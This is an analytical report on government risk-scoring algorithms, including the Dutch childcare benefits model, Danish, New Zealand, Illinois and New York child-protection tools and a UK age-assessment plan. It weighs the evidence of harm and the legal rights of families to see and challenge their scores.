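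*The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (Human Rights Watch, 2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan. A June 2026 report summarised by EIN says the software might help with first decisions, but that developers are unlikely to have tested it on people comparable to unaccompanied asylum seekers. The Home Office's own evaluation couldn't tell whether the poor results on photographs from first encounters came from the pictures or from the effects of the journey on young people's faces. Two scientists from the department's advisory committee on age assessment told Lighthouse Reports, for *Asylum by Algorithm*, that nobody had consulted them about the plan. The department had disbanded the committee days before announcing the plan.

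The Home Office has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the tests independently. In October 2026 Foxglove was still campaigning for the department to publish its impact assessments (*Email Shabana Mahmood*, 2026).

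## Why have some governments stopped scoring families?

Oregon has dropped its hotline score, Britain its visa streaming tool and Amsterdam its welfare model. A Danish municipality, New Zealand, Illinois and the Netherlands have also given up tools that scored families. Of those four, only Illinois said its scores predicted badly. The Dutch scandal harmed far more families than the other cases. Critics often cite it as proof of the harm risk scores can do, so it matters how much of that harm came from the score.

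### What the Dutch model scored

The Netherlands pays part of the cost of registered childcare for parents who work or study. Toeslagen, the benefits department of the tax authority, pays in advance based on what parents declare and later reclaims any excess. About 583,000 households received the benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported on it in July 2020 (*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*).

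From April 2013 to November 2019, a model scored new and changed claims for childcare and rent benefit each month. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament from the finance ministry, the score ran from 0 to 1 and estimated the risk that a claim contained a mistake. The average was 0.05, and more than 90 percent of claims scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for and held back the new or increased payment until they had finished. They did not see the score or the reason for the check.

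Toeslagen trained the model on claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. It later added claims the model had selected and others chosen at random. The inputs included income, benefit debts, the number of children and the distance from home to the childcare.

The model also used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials included this partly because a criminal group had recently brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names, and partly because staff found more mistakes in foreigners' claims. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score, but people with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. As the model processed more correct claims from foreigners, nationality carried less weight. Toeslagen removed nationality from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019.

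Another input was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which officials used as a proxy for how long the applicant had been in the country. The ministry told parliament about this only in April 2022, in the *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2022).

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it didn't select claims by nationality, and didn't correct this until 2019.

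### How a small mistake became a large debt

Staff who found something wrong with a flagged claim wrote to the parent asking for documents. The ministry admits that Toeslagen wrongly cut the benefit when papers didn't arrive or it failed to record them properly. Of the 15,813 people who received such a letter about childcare benefit, 7,293 didn't reply. Toeslagen stopped the benefit of 6,332 people without sending a reminder.

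The "all or nothing" approach made the repayments much larger, because Toeslagen reclaimed a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's contribution. Suppose a mother received €12,000 towards childcare costing €13,000, and paid only €800 of the remaining €1,000. Toeslagen could demand all €12,000, whereas cutting the benefit in proportion to the unpaid amount would have cost her about €185.

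Under the "80/20" approach, officials investigated groups of parents, such as the clients of one childminding agency, on the assumption that most were cheating. They also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and refused them an affordable repayment plan. These problems go back to about 2004, according to *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the Dutch statistics office CBS, so they predate the model by some nine years.

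The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry, the Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht*, blamed badly designed laws, officials who treated small mistakes as fraud, and serious failures by the branches of the state.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) argued that racial profiling was built into the design of the system, and that the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud as a result. The evidence for discrimination is strong. Single people, people with low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among the roughly 79,000 people whom staff checked after the model selected them between 2014 and 2019. The ministry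 replied that nationality alone could never get a claim selected. That may be true, but nationality could still have determined whether an applicant close to the cut-off was selected.

The claim about tens of thousands of false accusations overstates the model's role. Those 79,000 people include rent benefit claimants, who made up most of the selections. When the compensation agency had recognised more than 25,000 victims of the scandal, 5,439 of them were people the model had selected. The model's monthly selections therefore account for at most about a fifth of the recognised victims, and Toeslagen may also have harmed some of those people in other ways.

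Toeslagen also used the scores more widely than officials had admitted. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that Toeslagen hadn't used the model in its group fraud investigations. Four months later it reported that a screening team had added the scores to fraud tips and could pass them on to those investigations. Toeslagen had also used the scores to select addresses for joint inspections with other agencies. Nobody knows how many parents this affected, so the one-fifth estimate leaves out some of the model's influence.

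Staff lowered the benefit in more than two thirds of the cases they checked. A cut did not necessarily mean that the model had found a real error, because a family could lose money it was entitled to by not answering a letter. Toeslagen also used the results of these checks to retrain the model, so if poorer or foreign parents had more trouble answering the letters, the model would have learned to select more people like them.

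Toeslagen stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it had not properly described the privacy risks, as European data protection law requires. The ministry now accepts that it should never have used the model in that form, but in 2021 it was already developing a replacement that could also steer people towards help.

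### Were children taken into care because of the scandal?

The statistics office, CBS, estimates that courts placed 2,090 children of recognised victims in care between January 2015 and June 2022. The justice ministry's lists contain 3,532 children for whom a judge authorised a removal, including some who went to live with their other parent. The ministry doesn't have the removal dates, so some of these removals may have happened before the family's benefit trouble began. Both counts leave out placements that parents agreed to, sometimes under pressure.

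Statistics Netherlands (CBS) examined whether the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had caused extra child protection orders, which include supervision at home as well as removals. It studied just under 5,000 parents whom the benefits office, Toeslagen, had first wronged between 2012 and 2018. It compared them with all other recipients of childcare benefit and with a matched group of similar income, family type and origin.

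| Households with a child protection order | Year before the harm | At any time in the three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | About 3% | About 4% |
| Matched families | About 3% | About 4% |
| Other benefit recipients | Under 1% | About 1% |

Victims' families had far more child protection orders than other recipients, but so did similar families unaffected by the scandal. CBS found no evidence that the scandal had raised the rate of orders, either overall or among single parents, low-income families or families of foreign origin.

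That is weaker than finding that it caused no removals. If the matched group was as large as the group of victims, chance could have hidden a rise of about three quarters of a percentage point, equal to nearly 40 of the 5,000 households. CBS also didn't know how much each family had to repay, so it couldn't distinguish a debt of €1,500 from one of €50,000. There were too few removals to study on their own.

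The government-appointed Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen came to a different view in *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025). After formal interviews with 35 children and 64 parents, it concluded that in nearly all the families, the scandal had done enough damage at home to lead to a child's removal. Parents described debts that led to depression, lost jobs and broken relationships. The interviews are good evidence of how a debt can end in a removal, but they can't show how often this happened, because families who believed the two were linked had more reason to come forward and the commission had no comparison group.

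Researchers for the Dutch judiciary read the files of 397 of the removed children and found that judges had removed none of them for financial problems alone, according to Skipr's *Rechtspraak wil meer aandacht voor schulden bij jeugdzorg*. That doesn't contradict the commission, since a file may record a mother's breakdown but not the tax demand that caused it. The scandal probably caused some removals, but the studies don't show how many, and they don't link any removal to the model's score.

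### Compensation, six years on

The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, after promising every victim at least €30,000. The number of recognised victims has since passed 40,000. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved and internal documents, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, help for the real victims slowed down, and the ministry will not ask for the money back.

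Parents whose losses exceeded the basic payment can claim more, either through a government website or through SGH, a foundation that works out the damage from the parent's account of what happened. In September 2026 SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and needed to reach at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Four in five parents choose SGH, although the website is about three times as fast. In October the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines (Enneking (2026), *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

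### Gladsaxe: points for a missed dentist's appointment

Gladsaxe, a municipality outside Copenhagen, wanted to find vulnerable children before anybody reported them. It planned to link records from different public services and give every family with children a points total. AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, reported in a 2019 survey of automated decisions in Europe that a parent's mental illness counted for 3,000 points, a missed doctor's appointment for 1,000, unemployment for 500 and a missed dentist's appointment for 300.

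Gladsaxe needed a legal exemption to combine this information without parents' consent, and it never got one. In 2018 the national government proposed letting municipalities across Denmark do the same, which turned a local experiment into a national argument about surveillance. That December, thieves stole a municipal computer holding unencrypted data on 20,620 Gladsaxe residents. The proposal stalled and the municipality gave up its plan. The tool never went into regular use, so nobody learned whether a high score indicated danger.

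### New Zealand: "not lab rats"

Vaithianathan, who later led the work on the AFST, built an earlier model for New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development in 2012. It used benefit and child protection records to predict which young children would have a confirmed finding of maltreatment by age five. The model had an AUC of 0.76, the same as Version 2 of the AFST. Nearly half of the children it ranked in the top tenth for risk later had such a finding.

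The ministry then proposed to score children born in 2015, do nothing with the scores, and check two years later which children had come to harm. The minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study. The news site Stuff reported in July 2015 that she had written on the officials' briefing, "Not on my watch! These are children, not lab rats."

She objected that officials would be watching children they believed to be in danger. The officials had a reasonable scientific motive, because acting on a score can change the outcome it predicts, and the families would still have received the usual services. But the developers had already tested the model on past births, so a live study would mainly have checked whether it still worked on new data. That is a modest benefit given the ethical problem.

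### Illinois: a 100 percent chance of death or injury

Illinois bought its tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, from two Florida organisations, the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner Mindshare Technology. The tool scored children named in hotline reports from 1 to 100 for the risk that they would be killed or severely injured within two years. In December 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the state was ending the programme, which had cost $366,000. The child welfare director, Beverly Walker, told the paper that the tool "didn't seem to be predicting much".

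The *Tribune* obtained state data showing that the software had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher of being killed or badly hurt within two years. It had given 369 of them, all under nine, a probability of 100 percent. Taken literally, these scores meant that nearly 3,700 of the 4,100 would be expected to be killed or badly hurt in that time. The volume of alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Meanwhile, the software gave little warning before several children died in widely reported cases.

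The extreme probabilities are much stronger evidence against the tool than the missed deaths, because deaths are so rare that even a good model will miss some. Those probabilities suggest that the scores were badly calibrated, or that the vendor had presented a ranking as a probability. An Eckerd spokesman conceded that the wording was confusing. The state's records also contained data-entry errors, and the vendors treated the calculation as proprietary, so caseworkers could not tell whether a wrong score came from the records or the formula.

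### Faulty models and faulty institutions

| Tool | Why officials stopped | Faults in the model | Faults in the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch benefits model | Broke data protection rules | Used nationality; learned from its own selections | Reclaimed whole years of benefit; lost documents; reused scores |
| Gladsaxe | No legal permission to link the data | Untested points | Planned to link records without consent |
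| New Zealand | Minister objected to watching children without helping | About half of its top-tenth flags were wrong | Proposed a live study before winning political support |
| Illinois | Poor predictions | Implausible probabilities | Bad records; bought a score it couldn't inspect |

Developers can fix most of the faults in the third column by removing an input or recalibrating the scores. Those fixes would have done little for a Dutch parent who owed €12,000 because of a €200 mistake, and a perfectly accurate model would have sent more parents with small mistakes into the same process. The Illinois tool's errors, however, would have misled even a careful agency.

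Objections about consent and secrecy are harder to judge. Child protection agencies can't ask permission of parents they suspect of abuse, and most have legal powers to use records without it. That argument is weaker for Gladsaxe, which would have scored every family, though most weren't suspected of anything. Political pressure can also end a tool before anyone learns whether it works, as happened in Denmark and New Zealand.

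### Do scores keep families away from help?

Critics worry that parents will avoid a service if using it raises their family's score. In Gladsaxe, a mother with depression could have avoided 3,000 points by hiding her illness instead of seeking treatment. Version 2 of the AFST counted publicly funded mental health treatment, so parents in Allegheny had a similar reason to avoid it.

There is good evidence that parents fear child protection. The sociologist Kelley Fong interviewed 83 low-income mothers in Rhode Island for a 2019 article, *Concealment and Constraint*. Most kept using clinics, schools and other services, but hid hardship and problems at home from staff who might report them. In the Netherlands, one parent told the removals commission that her children don't dare to ask for help in case they have to deal with youth services again. But these families feared reports and removals,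 and few could have known about a score.

No study appears to have measured whether a score adds to that fear. Total hospital use didn't fall in the Colorado trial, but families there had little way of knowing whether the screeners had seen a score. A better test would compare the use of publicly funded mental health treatment in Allegheny and neighbouring counties before and after August 2016, and again after the press coverage of 2022. Meanwhile, agencies can remove the incentive by leaving voluntary treatment out of the model, as the developers of Hello Baby did.

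### What takes the score's place

Defenders of scoring point out that somebody still has to choose which families to visit after a tool is dropped. Unaided judgement makes large errors too, including the unwarranted racial disparities that Baron and colleagues measured. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials, separately from the model, had also discriminated by nationality when they looked for organised fraud. Illinois had adopted its tool after a series of child deaths under the old methods.

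This is a strong argument against assuming that withdrawing a tool makes families safer, but a weaker defence of any particular tool, because the agency still has to show that its staff decide better with the score than without it. The Colorado trial offers some evidence of that for one county. Illinois, the Dutch tax authority and Gladsaxe had no such evidence. Agencies also have alternatives to both scores and hunches. Oregon moved to a points checklist, and Toeslagen could have checked a random sample of claims and asked parents to repay only what they owed.

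## Can a family see, correct or challenge its score?

Dutch parents received a letter asking for their documents, but a family singled out by a child protection score usually receives no notice. This is because the score leads to a visit or a review that might have happened anyway. New York City's child protection agency, the Administration for Children's Services (ACS), has scored families since 2017, and several parents and lawyers first heard of the scoring from a reporter.

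### How New York chooses cases for review

ACS runs about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them. Since May 2018, ACS has used a model to choose which ones. Early in an investigation, the model estimates for each child the chance that investigators will substantiate an allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next two years. ACS calls this "severe harm", although the definition doesn't require a serious injury. As with the AFST, the highest-scoring child sets the score for the case.

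Reviewers look for gaps in the investigation and raise them with the field office. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*, a senior specialist can also tell investigators to take steps they might have skipped. ACS spokeswoman Marisa Kaufman said these can include interviews with relatives, referrals to services and consultations with the agency's lawyers. The score therefore does not determine whether a child is removed, but a flagged family may face a more thorough investigation.

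The Markup, an investigative newsroom, obtained ACS's internal audit of the model through a public records request. The model used 279 variables, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls about the child. It left out race, but the auditors accepted that geography could partly stand in for it. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019) had listed the child's race among about 200 predictors, so ACS seems to have removed it later.

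Weiner and Chor describe records of about 200,000 children from investigations that ended in 2013 and 2014. Investigators later substantiated severe harm for 5.7 percent of them. Reports that ACS trained the model on the cases in which children came to serious harm are slightly misleading, since a model also needs the other cases to learn what distinguishes them. Flagging the 15 percent of children with the highest scores would have caught half of the severe harm cases and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the other children. That is about 28 correct flags and 113 wrong ones per 1,000 children, a precision of 20 percent. ACS reviews a smaller share of cases, which should raise precision, but its auditors still concluded that the flags were "more likely to be incorrect than correct".

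ACS has since retrained the model. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the city's disclosure for 2025, describes 815,284 training records from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. ACS tested the model on another 205,241 records from the same years, so the test doesn't show how well it predicts later cases. The entry gives no accuracy figures and doesn't specify whether ACS kept siblings together when it divided the records. Failing to do so inflated the AFST's first results.

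### The audit and the agency's defence

The auditors found that the model identified past cases of harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker who abused drugs or alcohol. They also found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", according to a critical essay in Defector. ACS attributed this partly to real differences between the groups and partly to biases in its data. The essay doesn't specify whether the variation was in the scores or in their accuracy, and only a gap in accuracy would show that the tool served some groups worse. The training records raise concerns about both, because callers report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families.

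Kaufman told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free of bias and that ACS checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group. She also said that staff make every decision and that few cases end in removal. These are fair points about a tool that allocates reviews, and a review may help a family by catching careless work.

But ACS hasn't studied whether the reviews change what happens to children. Kaufman said that an experiment wasn't feasible, but ACS could study this without taking a review away from anyone. Because the unit can review only about 6 percent of investigations, ACS could compare cases just above the cut-off with cases just below it, as Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey did in Allegheny.

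### Six tools

The city's disclosure confirms that ACS used six predictive tools in 2025:

| Tool | First used | What it predicts | What ACS does with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol (the severe-harm model) | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse | Chooses investigations for review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | A confirmed allegation of maltreatment | Compares service providers with similar caseloads |
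| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | An application to a homeless shelter | Helps choose families for 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | Number of open cases by area | Assigns staff |
| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | Low risk of repeat maltreatment | Finds low-risk families who have had services for a long time |
| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | A confirmed allegation of maltreatment | Assigns specialists to planning meetings |

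Some of these uses could benefit families, for example if a manager notices that a parent has spent a year in services she doesn't need. But ACS has also extended the severe-harm model to families on its gentler track, which avoids a formal investigation. Local Law 35 requires the city to publish a list of these tools every year, but families can't learn from it whether a tool has flagged their case.

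Washington (2025), in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, interviewed 13 Black parents ACS had investigated. Only two had known about its algorithms. One mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, went to the police after her child's father assaulted her, and an officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. Kassy signed a release for her son's medical records without reading it closely because she wanted the caseworker to leave. ACS closed her case without finding maltreatment. Thirteen parents can't represent everyone ACS investigates, but the interviews show how a caseworker's notes and a hurried signature can become data for a model.

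### What a challenge needs

To challenge a score, a parent needs to know that it exists, see the facts behind it, understand how those facts affected it, and reach a person who can change the result. In the invented Allegheny case, the software estimated a 31 percent chance that the two-year-old boy would be removed from his home. Suppose it had matched his father to another man's jail record. Deleting that record would take 0.5 off the boy's total and lower the estimate to 21 percent, which could take him out of the high-risk protocol. His father could easily have spotted the mistake, but only if the county had shown him the record.

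A different challenge arises when a record is correct but misleading, such as a ten-year-old prison term. There the parent needs somebody with the authority to discount it. Neither the AFST nor the New York model gives parents a way to do either:

| Requirement | AFST | New York's severe-harm model |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The county publicises the tool but doesn't tell families their scores | The city lists the tool, but ACS doesn't tell families, lawyers or caseworkers when it flags a case |
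| Inputs | The county publishes the variable names and gives out the weights on request | The city names broad types of data; reporters got the variables through a records request |
| Reasons | The screener sees a number or a label | Nobody in the review or investigation sees the score |
| A person who can change the result | A supervisor can override the default, but a parent can't request this | Staff decide what happens after a flag, but a parent can't contest the flag |

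Allegheny comes closer, because an outside researcher can find out how the AFST works in general. In draft guidelines that Weiner and Chor reproduce, ACS promised outsiders technical documents describing the model's predictors, performance and intended uses, but the city's annual entries contain far less than that.

Parents are also unlikely to learn about a score in court. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that nothing in the evidence her colleagues receive from ACS suggests that the agency uses such tools.

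A county can't hear an appeal before every visit, since a child may be in immediate danger. But it could tell parents afterwards that it had used a score, show them their records and correct any mistakes before the next referral. A correction would help even if the investigation was justified, because the same error could raise every later score.

### Reasons to keep a score secret

Agencies have a good reason to keep scores from investigators, because a high score might lead them to see danger in an untidy kitchen. Allegheny County applied the same reasoning to courts. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the county resisted when a judge asked to see a family's score, saying it didn't want the number to influence the case. EFF argues that a score too unreliable for a judge shouldn't decide whom to investigate. That isn't quite fair, because a weak statistical clue can help a screener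 choose between families and still be poor evidence against a particular parent. But the county's argument doesn't justify keeping the score from the parents' lawyer, who could use it to find errors and has no reason to hold it against them.

Fear of cheating is a weaker reason for secrecy. The Home Office can plausibly say that an organiser of sham marriages would study its criteria, but a mother can't change how many referrals her family has had. Some inputs depend on her behaviour, such as whether she seeks treatment, but agencies can leave voluntary treatment out of the model.

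Privacy is a more serious obstacle. The AFST combines records about everyone in a household, so a full explanation could reveal a grandmother's addiction treatment or a partner's jail term. The county could show each adult only their own records and describe the rest in general terms. Even this incomplete explanation would have exposed the mistaken match in the example.

The strongest argument for showing families their scores is that agencies miss their own errors. For more than a year, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) displayed scores calculated without parts of families' histories. Parents who could see their scores would have had good reason to report those that were wrongly high, though few would have complained about the many that were too low.

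### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates tools by their intended use. Its list of "high-risk" uses includes assessing the risks posed by people who enter the EU and helping officials examine applications for visas, asylum or residence. It also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits and services, or reducing and reclaiming them, which would have covered the Dutch benefits model. An agency can claim an exemption for a tool that only does preparatory work, unless the tool profiles people. An immigration ministry therefore couldn't avoid the rules just because an officer signs the decision.

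The list doesn't name child protection. A model used to ration voluntary help, like Hello Baby's, might count as one used to decide access to a public service. Hotline scores are used to choose whom to investigate, and an investigation is hard to describe as a benefit. On a plain reading, hotline scores fall outside the list, although a court could take a broader view.

The main duties, which include testing, human oversight and telling people about the system, don't yet apply even to the listed uses. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on the 27th according to the law firm Cooley. The duties for uses such as migration and access to essential services now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation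 when an official bases a significant decision on a high-risk tool, but that right depends on the same classification and will probably help few families before then.

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already lets people ask an agency for the data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected. It also gives them a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. Where the law allows such a decision, they must be able to contest it and have a person review it.

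EU limits on "solely" automated decisions can cover a score even when an official makes the final decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily. A family would have a strong argument if it could show that officials almost always followed the score. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and that handing over a formula isn't enough. Countries can restrict these rights to protect children or investigations, so a parent might still be told little. Britain kept similar rights after Brexit but relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025.

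### Canadian and American rules

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments, including the one that sorts visa applications. It doesn't cover child protection, which the provinces run. It applies to tools that assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. Departments must give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them. An applicant can receive all of this and still not understand what happened, as the confused posters on Reddit showed.

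No general US law gives a parent the right to see a risk score. The Child Abuse Prevention and Treatment Act requires states that accept its grants to let people appeal an official finding of maltreatment, but a risk score isn't such a finding. The same law lets agencies keep unsubstantiated reports on file for future risk assessments, so a malicious call can raise a family's score even after investigators have cleared the parents. Jasmine Mitchell, a New York mother who blames an ex-boyfriend and a business partner for two unfounded cases, told The Markup that she is still in the database.

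The U.S. Constitution may help people challenge a formula that a government uses to take something away from them. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that Idaho had violated disabled people's right to due process by setting their care budgets with an unreliable tool. Those plaintiffs had lost money, but a family whose score leads to an extra review has a weaker claim, because courts may not regard closer scrutiny as a loss.

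A 2025 White House memorandum directs federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when they use "high-impact" AI. It could cover immigration tools, but it doesn't apply to county child protection hotlines. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI in important decisions, then postponed it. New York City's law requires the annual list but doesn't give flagged families a right to notice or an appeal.

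### The federal push for more models

In March 2026 ACF published its brief urging states to adopt predictive models. ACF argued that the models are more accurate and consistent than manual checklists and need far less staff time. It also cited randomised trials and other studies as evidence that the models could improve safety, reduce disparities and make decisions easier to scrutinise.

Risk scores could improve safety and reduce disparities, but the Colorado and Allegheny results are uncertain. The evidence that scores make decisions more consistent is weaker still, since Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no improvement in consistency in the AFST's first years. A record of the model's recommendations can make officials more accountable, but only to people who are allowed to see it.

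FREOPP endorsed the brief, asking whether workers should keep making life-and-death decisions without all the available information. Critics seem to have responded more to the wider policy than to the brief's individual claims. Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) reports concerns about bias and surveillance. Linda Spears, head of the Child Welfare League of America, called the technology useful but said it wouldn't fix every cause of poor decisions, especially during a staffing crisis.

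The Administration for Children and Families (ACF) followed the brief with $6 million in grants to Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation (OFA Peer TA, *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions*, 2026). In *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), ACF asks grantees to involve families in design and oversight, monitor the model, and consider when staff should override it. The project requirements don't include telling a family about its score or hearing an appeal.

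The conditions also forbid spending the money on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, as far as the law permits. Elsewhere they call for applicants with expertise in reducing bias, so an agency could reasonably argue that comparing error rates by race is allowed. A cautious agency might skip the comparison, and could not then tell whether its model wrongly flags one group more often.

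### From audits to abolition

Some reformers want outside oversight of the models. In 2025 Jennifer Gutiérrez, a New York City councilmember, proposed external teams to oversee automated tools. The New York Civil Liberties Union supports a state bill, the Digital Fairness Act, that would require a civil rights audit before an agency uses such a tool, and would let people know about a decision and contest it. The bill is stronger for including both, because an audit can reveal patterns that no single family could see but can't catch errors in a record that only the family would recognize.

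*Family Surveillance by Algorithm*, a 2021 ACLU survey by Samant, Horowitz and colleagues, also suggested training models on how agencies and services perform instead of on parents' behaviour. New York's Prevention Score Card does some of this by comparing providers, but it still scores every child to do so. EFF would go further and bar governments from using these tools for any decision that determines people's rights. Agencies would probably reply that a hotline score or a review list determines nothing by itself, so the ban would need to say whether it covered such scores and lists.

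Other critics want to end the scoring, and some want to end the investigations too. Joyce McMillan, who runs the New York group Just Making A Change for Families and has herself faced ACS investigations, says officials treat poverty as neglect. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform calls the scores self-fulfilling, because a family that is still poor a year later is likely to face the same accusation again. According to Defector, 75 percent of ACS cases in 2023 alleged only neglect, and investigators did not substantiate almost 80 percent of all cases. On this view, the city should investigate far fewer families, rather than just choose them better. It could spend the money on housing and childcare, and would not need a model to ration 100 vouchers.

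Dropping the severe-harm model alone wouldn't achieve that, because ACS would still open as many cases and might go back to choosing among them by its older, less accurate criteria. Abolishing the investigations too would raise the harder question of who would respond when a child is being beaten. Supporters of abolition can cite a study of 3.4 million foster care records, reported by Defector, that found no link between removals and child deaths. But deaths are rare, and the study doesn't show whether removals or investigations prevent injuries that children survive.
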